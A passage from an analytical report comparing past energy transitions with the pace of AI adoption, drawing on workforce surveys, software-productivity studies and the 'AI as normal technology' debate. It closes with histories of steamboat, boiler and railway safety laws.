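Sovacool's conclusion is closer to his critics' than the dispute suggests. He thinks both sides are partly right, and that most transitions have been "cumulative rather than fully substitutive". He differs mainly in being more hopeful about the future, arguing that people may be able to speed up the next transition because they now know more about how transitions work. Grubler and colleagues accept that some places and sectors could change quickly but expect the whole transition to take many decades. The ten past successes can't settle this disagreement, because they happened in small markets and the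 question is whether the world market can change as quickly.

### Electricity in 2025

World electricity generation may have reached a turning point. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from a think tank that favours clean power, reports that low-carbon generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, while demand grew by 849 TWh. Fossil generation therefore fell by the difference, 38 TWh, or 0.2 percent. Coal fell by 63 TWh and gas rose slightly. 2025 was only the fifth year this century without a rise in fossil generation, and the first since the pandemic year of 2020.

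The model in the section on S-curves predicts that an incumbent shrinks once the newcomer's share exceeds g/k, the growth rate of demand divided by the newcomer's k. Ember's figures imply total generation of about 31,750 TWh in 2025 and 30,900 TWh in 2024, so g was about 2.7 percent. Renewables supplied 33.8 percent of the 2025 total, and nuclear power supplied slightly more than solar's 2,778 TWh, so the low-carbon share was about 42.5 percent, up from about 41 percent. The table applies the formula to all low-carbon sources and to solar power alone.

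| Newcomer | k in 2025 | Threshold g/k | Average share, 2024–2025 | Change in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low-carbon sources | 0.07 | 39% | 42% | −38 TWh |
| Solar power | 0.25 | 11% | 8% | +213 TWh |

Low-carbon sources as a group had just passed the threshold where their growth exceeded the growth in demand. Solar power alone had not, because its share was still small. It met 75 percent of the growth in demand, so all other sources together were still growing. Wind, hydropower and other low-carbon sources had to cover the rest before fossil generation could fall.

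This shows how narrow the margin was, though, as with motors and tractors, it doesn't test the model. At the current low-carbon share and k, fossil generation falls only if demand grows by less than about 3 percent a year. If demand grew by 4 percent, fossil generation would rise by about 1 percent, or roughly 180 TWh, almost five times the fall in 2025. The margin widens as the low-carbon share increases. At a share of 50 percent and the same k, the threshold for demand growth would be 3.5 percent.

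Fossil generation fell by 56 TWh in China and 52 TWh in India but rose by about 70 TWh in the rest of the world. India had strong hydropower and slower growth in demand than usual, and either could reverse in a dry or hot year. A global fall of 0.2 percent in one year is weak evidence for Ember's claim that the decline of fossil generation is "inevitable". Better evidence is the growth of solar output, which has been doubling about every three years, from 1,333 TWh in 2022 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, and is now large enough to outweigh normal growth in demand.

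According to the Energy Institute's yearly review of world energy statistics, the world used more coal, more oil and more gas in 2024 than in 2014, with gas growing most and coal least. Both this and Ember's reported 0.2 percent fall in fossil generation can be right. Ember counts only electricity, while most oil goes into vehicles, ships, aircraft and chemicals, and much coal and gas goes into furnaces and boilers. The 0.2 percent fall also followed years of growth, so it left fossil generation close to its record and well above its level ten years earlier.

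### Where the boundary matters and where it does not

Much of the argument over replacement comes from people using the same data to answer different questions. In *The trouble with transitioning*, Tooze asks whether the old fuels are still in the mix, and sees "Not much sign of transitions" in a chart of American energy use per person by fuel. The Breakthrough Institute asks whether people still depend on those fuels, and reproduces data from the same study by Suits and colleagues to argue that rich countries have been through a transition.

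Total use of an energy source can grow even as one of its main uses almost disappears. The United States got about 130 gigawatts from biomass in 1880 and about 170 in 2019, so biomass was not displaced in absolute terms. But the 1880 total consisted of firewood and animal feed, and by 2019 ethanol had replaced the feed, as Americans stopped feeding millions of working horses and began growing fuel for cars.

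Some apparent conflicts between sources come from differences in units. Fressoz writes that American railways burned more wood than coal until the late 1880s, while Suits and colleagues date transport's switch from wood to coal to 1871–1881. Fressoz often compares cubic metres of wood with tonnes of coal. Russian railways in 1913, for example, burned 7.7 million cubic metres of wood and 7.5 million tonnes of coal. These are nearly equal numbers, but the coal gave more than three times as much heat. If he compared the American fuels in the same way, wood could have stayed ahead in his figures well after coal began to supply more energy.

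Changing the boundary or the units cannot show whether growth in a new energy source causes people to use more of the old ones. There is good evidence of this for mine timber in Britain, since the mines could not have produced as much coal without props or some substitute. Fressoz himself thinks the direct link is weak for solar power. Making the panels takes steel, cement and silicon, but he says this emits relatively little carbon dioxide. He worries more about what people do with the electricity. If they use it to run two-tonne cars, those cars still need steel bridges and concrete roads, which take coal to build. The totals cannot show how much of that building would have happened anyway, with petrol cars on the same roads.

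## Surveys and forecasts of how fast AI is being put to use

Energy agencies count old and new fuels in comparable units, so anyone can check whether coal use fell as gas use grew. No such record exists for AI. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of whether people or firms use AI, which don't measure the use of older technologies. A few studies from 2026 also measure what happened to software output and payrolls. They are relevant to a dispute about whether AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, or only years.

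### Use among American workers

Some of the most detailed American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that has included questions on generative AI since August 2024. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) analyse four recent rounds, each of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. The polling company Qualtrics recruits them from a panel of volunteers rather than at random, so the researchers set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, and weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. The results also agree with official figures that the researchers did not adjust for, such as earnings, but people who join online panels may still be keener on new software than other people of the same age and income.

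The survey defines generative AI, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Another question covers use outside work. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs, 55 percent of adults under 65 used it outside work, and 62 percent did at least one of the two. The questions miss AI that people don't notice, such as suggested wording in an email program, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

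Use at work was 33 percent in mid-2024, according to Esposito and Zhang, who cite the same survey. If the rise to 45 percent follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, k is about 0.29 and the takeover time is about 15 years, not much longer than the diesel locomotive's 11. But the same curve implies that 10 percent of workers were using generative AI in mid-2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so use at work must have risen much faster at first and then slowed. Two data points aren't enough to tell whether the ceiling is well below 100 percent or whether curious people tried the tools early and everyone else is following more slowly.

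The growth has come from new users rather than heavier use. Average weekly hours among people who use generative AI at work have been flat since November 2024.

Bick and colleagues also showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI to help with. More than 80 percent of occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent had rates above 70 percent. The highest rate for any single task was 61 percent, for reading documents for technical information. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

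People who now use generative AI for only a few tasks may come to use it for more. More experienced users do use it for more tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tools on an obvious use and then apply them elsewhere. But enthusiasts would also start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so this pattern alone does not show that experience causes wider use.

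### The comparison with computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares how fast generative AI, personal computers and the internet spread, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread faster at work than the personal computer had. Use at work and at home combined had spread faster than that of both the computer and the internet. An earlier version of the paper found that generative AI had spread only as fast as the computer at work. Between the two versions, the estimated share of workers who had used generative AI on the job in the previous week rose from 23 to 27 percent, so a difference of a few percentage points can change the result.

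The starting date matters more. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they take to be the home computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995 and OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in February 2019. They also give dates for what they call the mass standard, which are 1981 for the IBM PC and November 2022 for ChatGPT. The table shows their figures counted from both sets of dates.

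| Technology and year | Workers using it on the job | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computer, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 | — |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | — |
| Generative AI, May 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

Generative AI has spread faster than the computer did, whether counted from GPT-2 or from ChatGPT. It has spread about as fast as the internet if counted from GPT-2, but has roughly twice the share that the internet had at the same age if counted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the fairer start for measuring how fast people took up a finished product, because few people outside research could do anything useful with GPT-2. GPT-2 is the better start for measuring how long the technology took to become useful.

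Price also affects the comparison, because a computer was a major purchase in 1984 and anyone with a phone can now try a chatbot for free. The share of workers who use a technology doesn't measure how many hours they use it. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that generative AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of American work hours in late 2024. A clerk who got a computer in 1984 might have used it for most of the day, so computers could have been used for a larger share of work hours than generative AI, even though a smaller share of workers used them.

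### Why the surveys disagree

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compiles several surveys and also puts generative AI use at 62 percent of adults under 65 in May 2026. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the surveys include Bick, Blandin and Deming's. It reports that nearly 90 percent of users use generative AI weekly, but only about a quarter use it daily. If the daily share applies to the whole 62 percent, about 15 percent of adults under 65 use it every day.

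The surveys on the Stanford page conflict on whether AI use at work is rising. Surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show continued growth towards 50 percent of workers, while a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

Figures for firms are much lower than figures for workers. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI to make their products or provide their services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to 17 or 18 percent. It was about 22 percent in July 2026 and, according to Esposito and Zhang, 24 percent in October. The new wording therefore added about as much in one month as real growth added in the next eleven. A chart that joins the two series without a break would show a sharp rise in late 2025 that may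 not have happened.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for anything | May 2026 | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | May 2026 | 45% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | October 2026 | 24% |

Several things affect the gap between the 45 percent of workers and the 24 percent of firms that report using AI. The Census Bureau's sample is mostly small businesses, whereas many workers have large employers. A worker may also use a chatbot on a personal account without the owner knowing, so both can answer truthfully even though their answers differ. In a firm that answers yes, however, one department may be using AI while the others have never tried it.

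Executives' forecasts are cautious. The Stanford page reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026, in which only 4 percent of firms on balance expected to start using AI within three years. Firms in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with rising use among workers, and executives have little record of forecasting this technology well.

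### Whether AI replaces anything yet

The established alternative to AI is usually a person doing the task without it. To find out whether AI is displacing that alternative, researchers need to know how much work is still done without AI, and software companies keep unusually good records of this. Developers submit their changes as pull requests, bundles of code that colleagues check before merging them into the product.

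In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they first used an AI tool with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

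The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out, but a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with months of use. Extra days of work explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was larger in code projects started since 2022 and barely present in old ones, much as electric motors helped most in factories built for them. The company was unusually well suited to AI because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and let developers choose when to start and how much to use them. He and his colleagues consider the result closer to an upper bound than an average.

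By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none. If each engineer's output had doubled, an engineer who used to write 100 pull requests without AI would now write roughly 20 that way. Work done without AI would therefore have fallen in absolute terms, as well as in share. This need not mean fewer engineers, because people still decided what to build and directed the tools.

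Each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months automated review covered more of them than human review did. When people did review changes, they increasingly approved them without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often, which suggests that quality did not fall. But the repair rate counts only faults that somebody notices, and code that nobody fully understands can take years to cause problems.

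Merged code also needs more work before it becomes a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. Some of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised.

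| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The software company set a target for the number of pull requests, which fall in the middle of this chain. A company that doubles its pull requests might increase its releases by much less than a third, based on Demirer and colleagues' figures.

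Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as code, and that code is a poor substitute for effort. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra effort. For a single stage with equal weight on both inputs, which is a simplification of their model, output is then

(0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

With effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. The gain shrinks further over several such stages. The limit rises if AI also takes over the later stages.

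Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for applications, including Apple's and Google's. New applications became more common from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The study could also have missed gains in software that companies write for themselves, which does not appear in these marketplaces.

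### Payrolls

Esposito and Zhang looked for AI's effects on employment across 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Both work at micro1, a company that supplies people to train and test AI models, so they have a professional interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. They found that workplaces that already existed when ChatGPT came out lost jobs, as existing workplaces normally do, but workplaces that opened afterwards added more jobs than were lost.

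Losses were hardly greater in industries where language models could do more of the work. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with an additional loss of 1.1 percent of 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9. The true effect could plausibly range from a small gain to a loss of almost 5 percent. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model of slow adoption predicts this result, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. The data are evidence against a sudden, large loss of jobs.

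Narrower groups show more change. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. In August 2026, the gap was 20 percent in a private tracker that copied the method. This relative decline is closer to share displacement than to absolute displacement. Danish administrative records, by contrast, ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after workers adopted AI. Overall, AI has clearly displaced hand-written code at one company enthusiastic about AI and may have reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but it has not visibly reduced employment across industries.

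### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology improves quickly. They argue that better models have to pass through several stages before they change how people work, and that each stage limits how quickly that can happen.

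A new method has to become a dependable product before it can be widely used. A model can score well on a test and still fail too often to be useful, and much of what a business knows is in its employees' heads, where no developer can train on it. In law, Narayanan and Kapoor's example, GPT-4 reportedly beat 90 percent of people who sat the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to test. Users then have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

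Organisations and laws change last, and least predictably, because many people have to agree. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost. The stages also affect one another. Developers learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it, so slow use delays the next improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety slows the whole cycle further where mistakes can cause serious harm, because developers can't let a product learn by making mistakes on patients or pedestrians. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing millions of games against itself. Driverless cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades.

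The studies of software developers partly support this. The company that told its engineers to use AI still needed ten months, and human review became the bottleneck. But the 2025 essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, and a doubling of pull requests within a year is a larger effect than that. However, AI is furthest ahead in software, and few other industries can test a product so cheaply.

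### A sepsis alarm and driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis predictor, the hospital tool described earlier that missed two thirds of cases, to show why safety slows AI adoption. The example only partly supports their argument. Hospitals installed the tool before researchers discovered how badly it performed, so safety concerns did not prevent its adoption, but those concerns later gave doctors a reason to stop trusting its alerts.

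Epic has since released a second version. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a preprint on why hospitals struggle to use AI, discusses a 2026 test of the new version at several hospitals. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the new version scored the one with sepsis higher 82 to 92 percent of the time, but only 13 to 26 percent of its alerts were correct.

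Both results can be true because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 30 patients in 1,000 develop it, and a tool catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the other 970. Staff get 121 alerts, 97 of them false. The preprint describes clinicians who acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them. A survey would count such a hospital as an adopter, even though the tool has little effect on care. A better model alone may not fix this while sepsis is uncommon and missed cases are dangerous enough that hospitals keep the alarm sensitive.

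Driverless cars are a better fit. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and its cars learned the roads city by city under close supervision. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three metropolitan areas in November 2025, so *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is out of date in saying that its cars are not available on freeways. The company says it gave about 15 million rides that year, more than three times as many as the year before. That is about 0.01 percent of the well over 100 billion car trips Americans make each year.

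Both sides can find support in these numbers. Driverless taxis are still marginal seventeen years after the project began, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if their share of trips tripled every year for six more years, it would rise from 0.01 percent to about 7 percent. Growth may not continue at that rate, because somebody has to build, charge and clean every car, and driving conditions differ in each new city.

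The history of the driverless-car industry also suggests that caution can help a company succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo moved carefully and did better than the other three. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence to operate in California after an accident, and closed. Uber had a poor safety record and sold its driverless unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations. This is a small sample, and Waymo's very rich parent company may also have contributed to its success.

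The survey of workers is a broader test of whether the seriousness of mistakes is the main limit on AI use, but its results are mixed. Only 10 percent of licensed practical nurses use generative AI at work, which fits that explanation, but 80 percent of personal financial advisers use it and only 8 percent of receptionists do. Much of the variation seems to come from whether a job consists of writing and analysis or of physical work and dealing with people face to face. In high-stakes fields, people may also use AI mainly for safe tasks. The guide cites a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, for example to transcribe notes, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

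### Replies to the slow view

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that the personal computer is the wrong comparison and argues that AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years rather than decades. One point in favour of this view is that AI, like search engines and social media, runs on networks and devices that people already have. The essay also argues that surveys of adults miss a lot of AI use inside companies' own systems, where one program may call a model thousands of times a day without any employee typing a prompt. That criticism is fair, but including this use would raise estimates of how much AI is used without showing how much had changed as a result.

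In response to the argument that AI spreads quickly because it is easy to access, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to work out what it is good for. ChatGPT apparently took two months to get 100 million users and about another year to get the next 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it also makes the change feel faster than it is, because people have to keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

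*Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that a capable enough AI might adapt itself to the job. It could read a company's files, learn its procedures and write the software that connects it to older systems. That would remove several of the limits on how fast AI is adopted. As of September 2025, people were still doing much of this work. The guide describes OpenAI sending engineers to customers such as John Deere, the tractor maker, to help farmers use AI for decisions about pesticides.

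The other possibility is that competition drives the change. A firm can safely put off adopting AI while its rivals do the same, but not if a start-up with ten employees begins to take its customers. Even if most established firms adopted AI slowly or never, the economy could still change quickly as new firms grew. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI helps people start a business. This is at most an early sign of that process, because starting a firm is much easier than displacing an old one. Competition can also cancel out the gains from AI. If lawyers on both sides of a case use it to draft twice as many documents, their clients may be no better off.

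In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of those limits lie outside the AI, since a smarter system still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish and for a regulator to approve the result. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

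Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a transformation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions are slow and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035. It disputes that AI is therefore like electricity, because a change can arrive gradually and still be larger than any before it.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Hours of use are more informative than the number of users or test scores. Neither of those can settle the argument, because both sides expect the number of users to rise, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds however capable the models become. If the average user's hours of AI use at work stay flat as the tools improve, habits and procedures are probably limiting adoption. If those hours rise sharply whenever a better model comes out, capability was the limit, and further progress should speed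 up adoption.

Companies that adopt AI later offer another test. The software company's gains grew as its developers gained experience, but better models came out during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of successive models. If a similar company starting from nothing in 2027 also takes ten months to double its output, people's learning is probably the slow part, but if it takes two, the tools have begun to adapt to the work.

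The gap between code and releases should narrow if AI takes over the later stages of production and persist if human judgement is the bottleneck. A narrower gap would be weak evidence if companies achieved it by dropping checks, so failure rates would also need to hold steady or fall. Similarly, faster expansion of driverless taxis from one city to the next would support the fast view if crashes per mile did not rise. If snow, new road layouts and local objections kept the work in each city as long as before, that would support the slow view.

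The key indicator for competition is the share of an industry's sales and employment that goes to firms founded since 2022. A rapid rise in the industries most open to AI would mean that the slowness of established firms protects them less than it used to. New firms took a long time to gain share in the computing era. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of private jobs by 1998.

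## Case histories of when safety rules arrived

If start-ups and better tools speed up AI adoption, people will have less time to make AI safe before it is widely used. The histories of older technologies show how long this work took, who did it and whether accidents fell afterwards. They also make it possible to test some common explanations of why safety rules come late.

### Three explanations for late rules

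In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and other material conditions usually change before the laws and customs for dealing with them, a delay he called cultural lag. His main example was workers' compensation, a system that pays injured workers a set amount without a lawsuit. Before it, an injured worker had to sue for negligence. The employer could win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk when taking the job, that the worker had been careless, or that a fellow worker's mistake had caused the injury.

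Ogburn had no accident counts for the early years, so he estimated them. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, trade and transport in 1870. At the death rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand a year, about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. He concluded that the country began to need compensation laws some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had none until just before 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

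Ogburn dated the start of that lag from when he judged the law ought to have changed, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics attacked the concept as subjective. He also analysed only cases in which the rules did not come first, so his analysis cannot show how common lags are.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a different problem in 1980. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it as too little knowledge early on and too little control later. By the time a technology's harms are clear, people and institutions have adjusted to it, and those who benefit from it resist changes. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as saying that change has by then become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". He advised preferring technologies that people can still correct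 after finding a mistake. This advice is less well known, and Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments.

The third explanation is that lawmaking is slower than invention. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that technologies used to spread slowly enough for regulation to catch up, citing the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. It also argues that innovators make the rules until governments act. If this explanation is right, most of the delay should come from the time legislatures take, and the technologies that spread fastest should have the longest lags.

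### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats were common on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries by about 1820, and people soon learned that their boilers could explode. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill failed. Alabama required inspections from 1826, and five other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws had almost no effect because each covered only travel within one state.

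Finding a remedy took longer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water turned into hydrogen and blew up.

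In 1830 an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But apart from publishing the report in its own journal, the institute printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 a government report containing long extracts from it reached more readers, with 10,000 copies printed. Around the same time, boat owners began to fit a separate pump that worked while the boat was docked, and glass gauges that showed the water level.

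The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat act in July 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in making engines or boilers. The act gave them no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

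The second act, of August 1852, was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The act also capped working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences. Western boat owners supported parts of it, including inspections at public expense. Some of the act failed, and *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a revolt by engineers against a safety device that the Treasury introduced under it.

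Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, which makes it possible to compare risk before and after each act. The rates below are averages of their yearly figures, and the last column shows the rates multiplied by the distance travelled.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
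| 1825–1838, before the first act | 34 | 286 | About 70 |
| 1839–1852, under the first act | 9 | 88 | About 110 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 2 | 28 | About 70 |

Travel became about ten times safer, but people travelled so much more that explosions killed as many people a year at the end of the period as at the beginning. A newspaper reader in 1850 would have seen deaths rising even though the risk of each journey was falling.

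The risk was already falling before 1838, although the table seems to credit both acts equally. Langlois and colleagues fitted a trend to the yearly rates, allowing for crowding and the age of the fleet, and tested whether explosions dropped below it after each act. They found no effect from the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, explosions were about 65 percent below the trend. The gap narrowed from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860 because the trend was falling. If the trend had continued at the same pace, it would have reached the 1853 rate in about 1864, so on this estimate the act brought the improvement forward by about 11 years.

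The new pumps and gauges spread at nearly the same time as the second act, so their effects are hard to separate. Langlois and colleagues tested for a drop in explosions starting in 1848 or 1850 and found none, which suggests that the act made the difference. Their finding about the first act is less secure. Explosions held at about 23 per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, then averaged 10 from 1839 to 1844. This sudden drop could be chance or a reaction to the *Moselle* explosion, but even weak inspections may have done some good.

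Other sources suggest a sharper fall in deaths than Langlois and colleagues' figures do. In a contemporary letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a man who had helped get the 1852 act passed claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the act's first seven months. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply ten deaths in the whole of 1853, but both could be true if the victims were crew or died later in the year. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the act. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger total probably includes fires and collisions.

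The series also ends before a disaster that would have made the act look less effective. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, puts the dead at over 1,700, more than all the explosions on the western rivers had killed between 1839 and 1852. The crew and army officials had ignored existing rules. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under central supervision and let them limit passenger numbers.

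### Factory boilers

At the time of the *Sultana* disaster in 1865, uniform rules governed boilers on passenger steamboats but generally not in factories. *Design World*, an engineering magazine, mistakenly says that there were no uniform boiler rules at the time. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and inspected the boilers it insured, but owners could avoid inspection by not buying insurance.

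In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler's steel plates overlapped where rivets joined them, and a crack had formed under the overlap, where no inspector could see it. Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules in 1907. Other states started to write their own, which meant manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 and published a common code in 1915, which states and cities gradually wrote into law.

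Massachusetts began regulating factory boilers 55 years after Congress had required yearly pressure tests on passenger steamboats. The hazard and much of the remedy were the same. But Congress had clear authority over travel between states and little over factories, and factory explosions mostly killed workers, whose families seldom won much money in court.

The boiler code's effect is harder to measure. Factories were switching from their own steam engines to purchased electricity in the same decades, so explosions would have become rarer anyway.

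### Railway brakes and couplers

American railways joined their wagons with a link and a pin. Workers stood between two wagons as they came together, guided the link into its slot and dropped the pin. Many lost fingers, hands or their lives. To stop a freight train, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a handwheel on each wagon. Railways were in wide use by about 1850, and their workers knew the danger from the start, but people did not generally accept that railways should prevent it until about 1880, when states began to pass coupler laws.

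Inventors had offered remedies by then. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked when two wagons met. Passenger trains adopted air brakes quickly, but on a long freight train the front wagons braked first and the rear ones crashed into them. Trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887 exposed the problem, and Westinghouse solved it with a faster valve. In 1887 the association of railway car builders chose Janney's design as its standard. Freight trains therefore had no working remedy until 1887, years after the patents.

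Even then, railways had a good reason to hesitate, because they constantly exchanged wagons. A company that fitted the new coupler still had to connect it to other companies' old ones, which was at least as dangerous as before. It had to pay to refit its own wagons straight away, but would get most of the benefit only after the others had switched too. A law can solve this problem by setting one deadline for everybody. Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer who became an Iowa railway commissioner, campaigned for such a law, and President Benjamin Harrison repeatedly asked Congress for one.

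The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers and enough air brakes for the engine driver to control the train. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the deadline to August 1900. The act also stopped employers from arguing that a worker hurt by a wagon that violated it had accepted the risk.

Courts then had to decide what the act meant. A few days after the deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types did not lock together. Lower courts ruled that the railway had obeyed the law. In 1904 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the couplers had to work with each other.

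Coupling accidents killed about 430 railway workers and injured more than 11,000 in 1893. By 1902 they killed fewer than 200 and injured fewer than 3,000, although the railways employed about a third more people. Total deaths among railway workers still rose slightly, from about 2,700 to nearly 3,000, because traffic had grown and the new equipment did not reduce many other dangers. The fall in coupling accidents is good evidence that the couplers worked, but weaker evidence that the act did, since some railways had begun to fit them before 1893.

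### Electrical wiring

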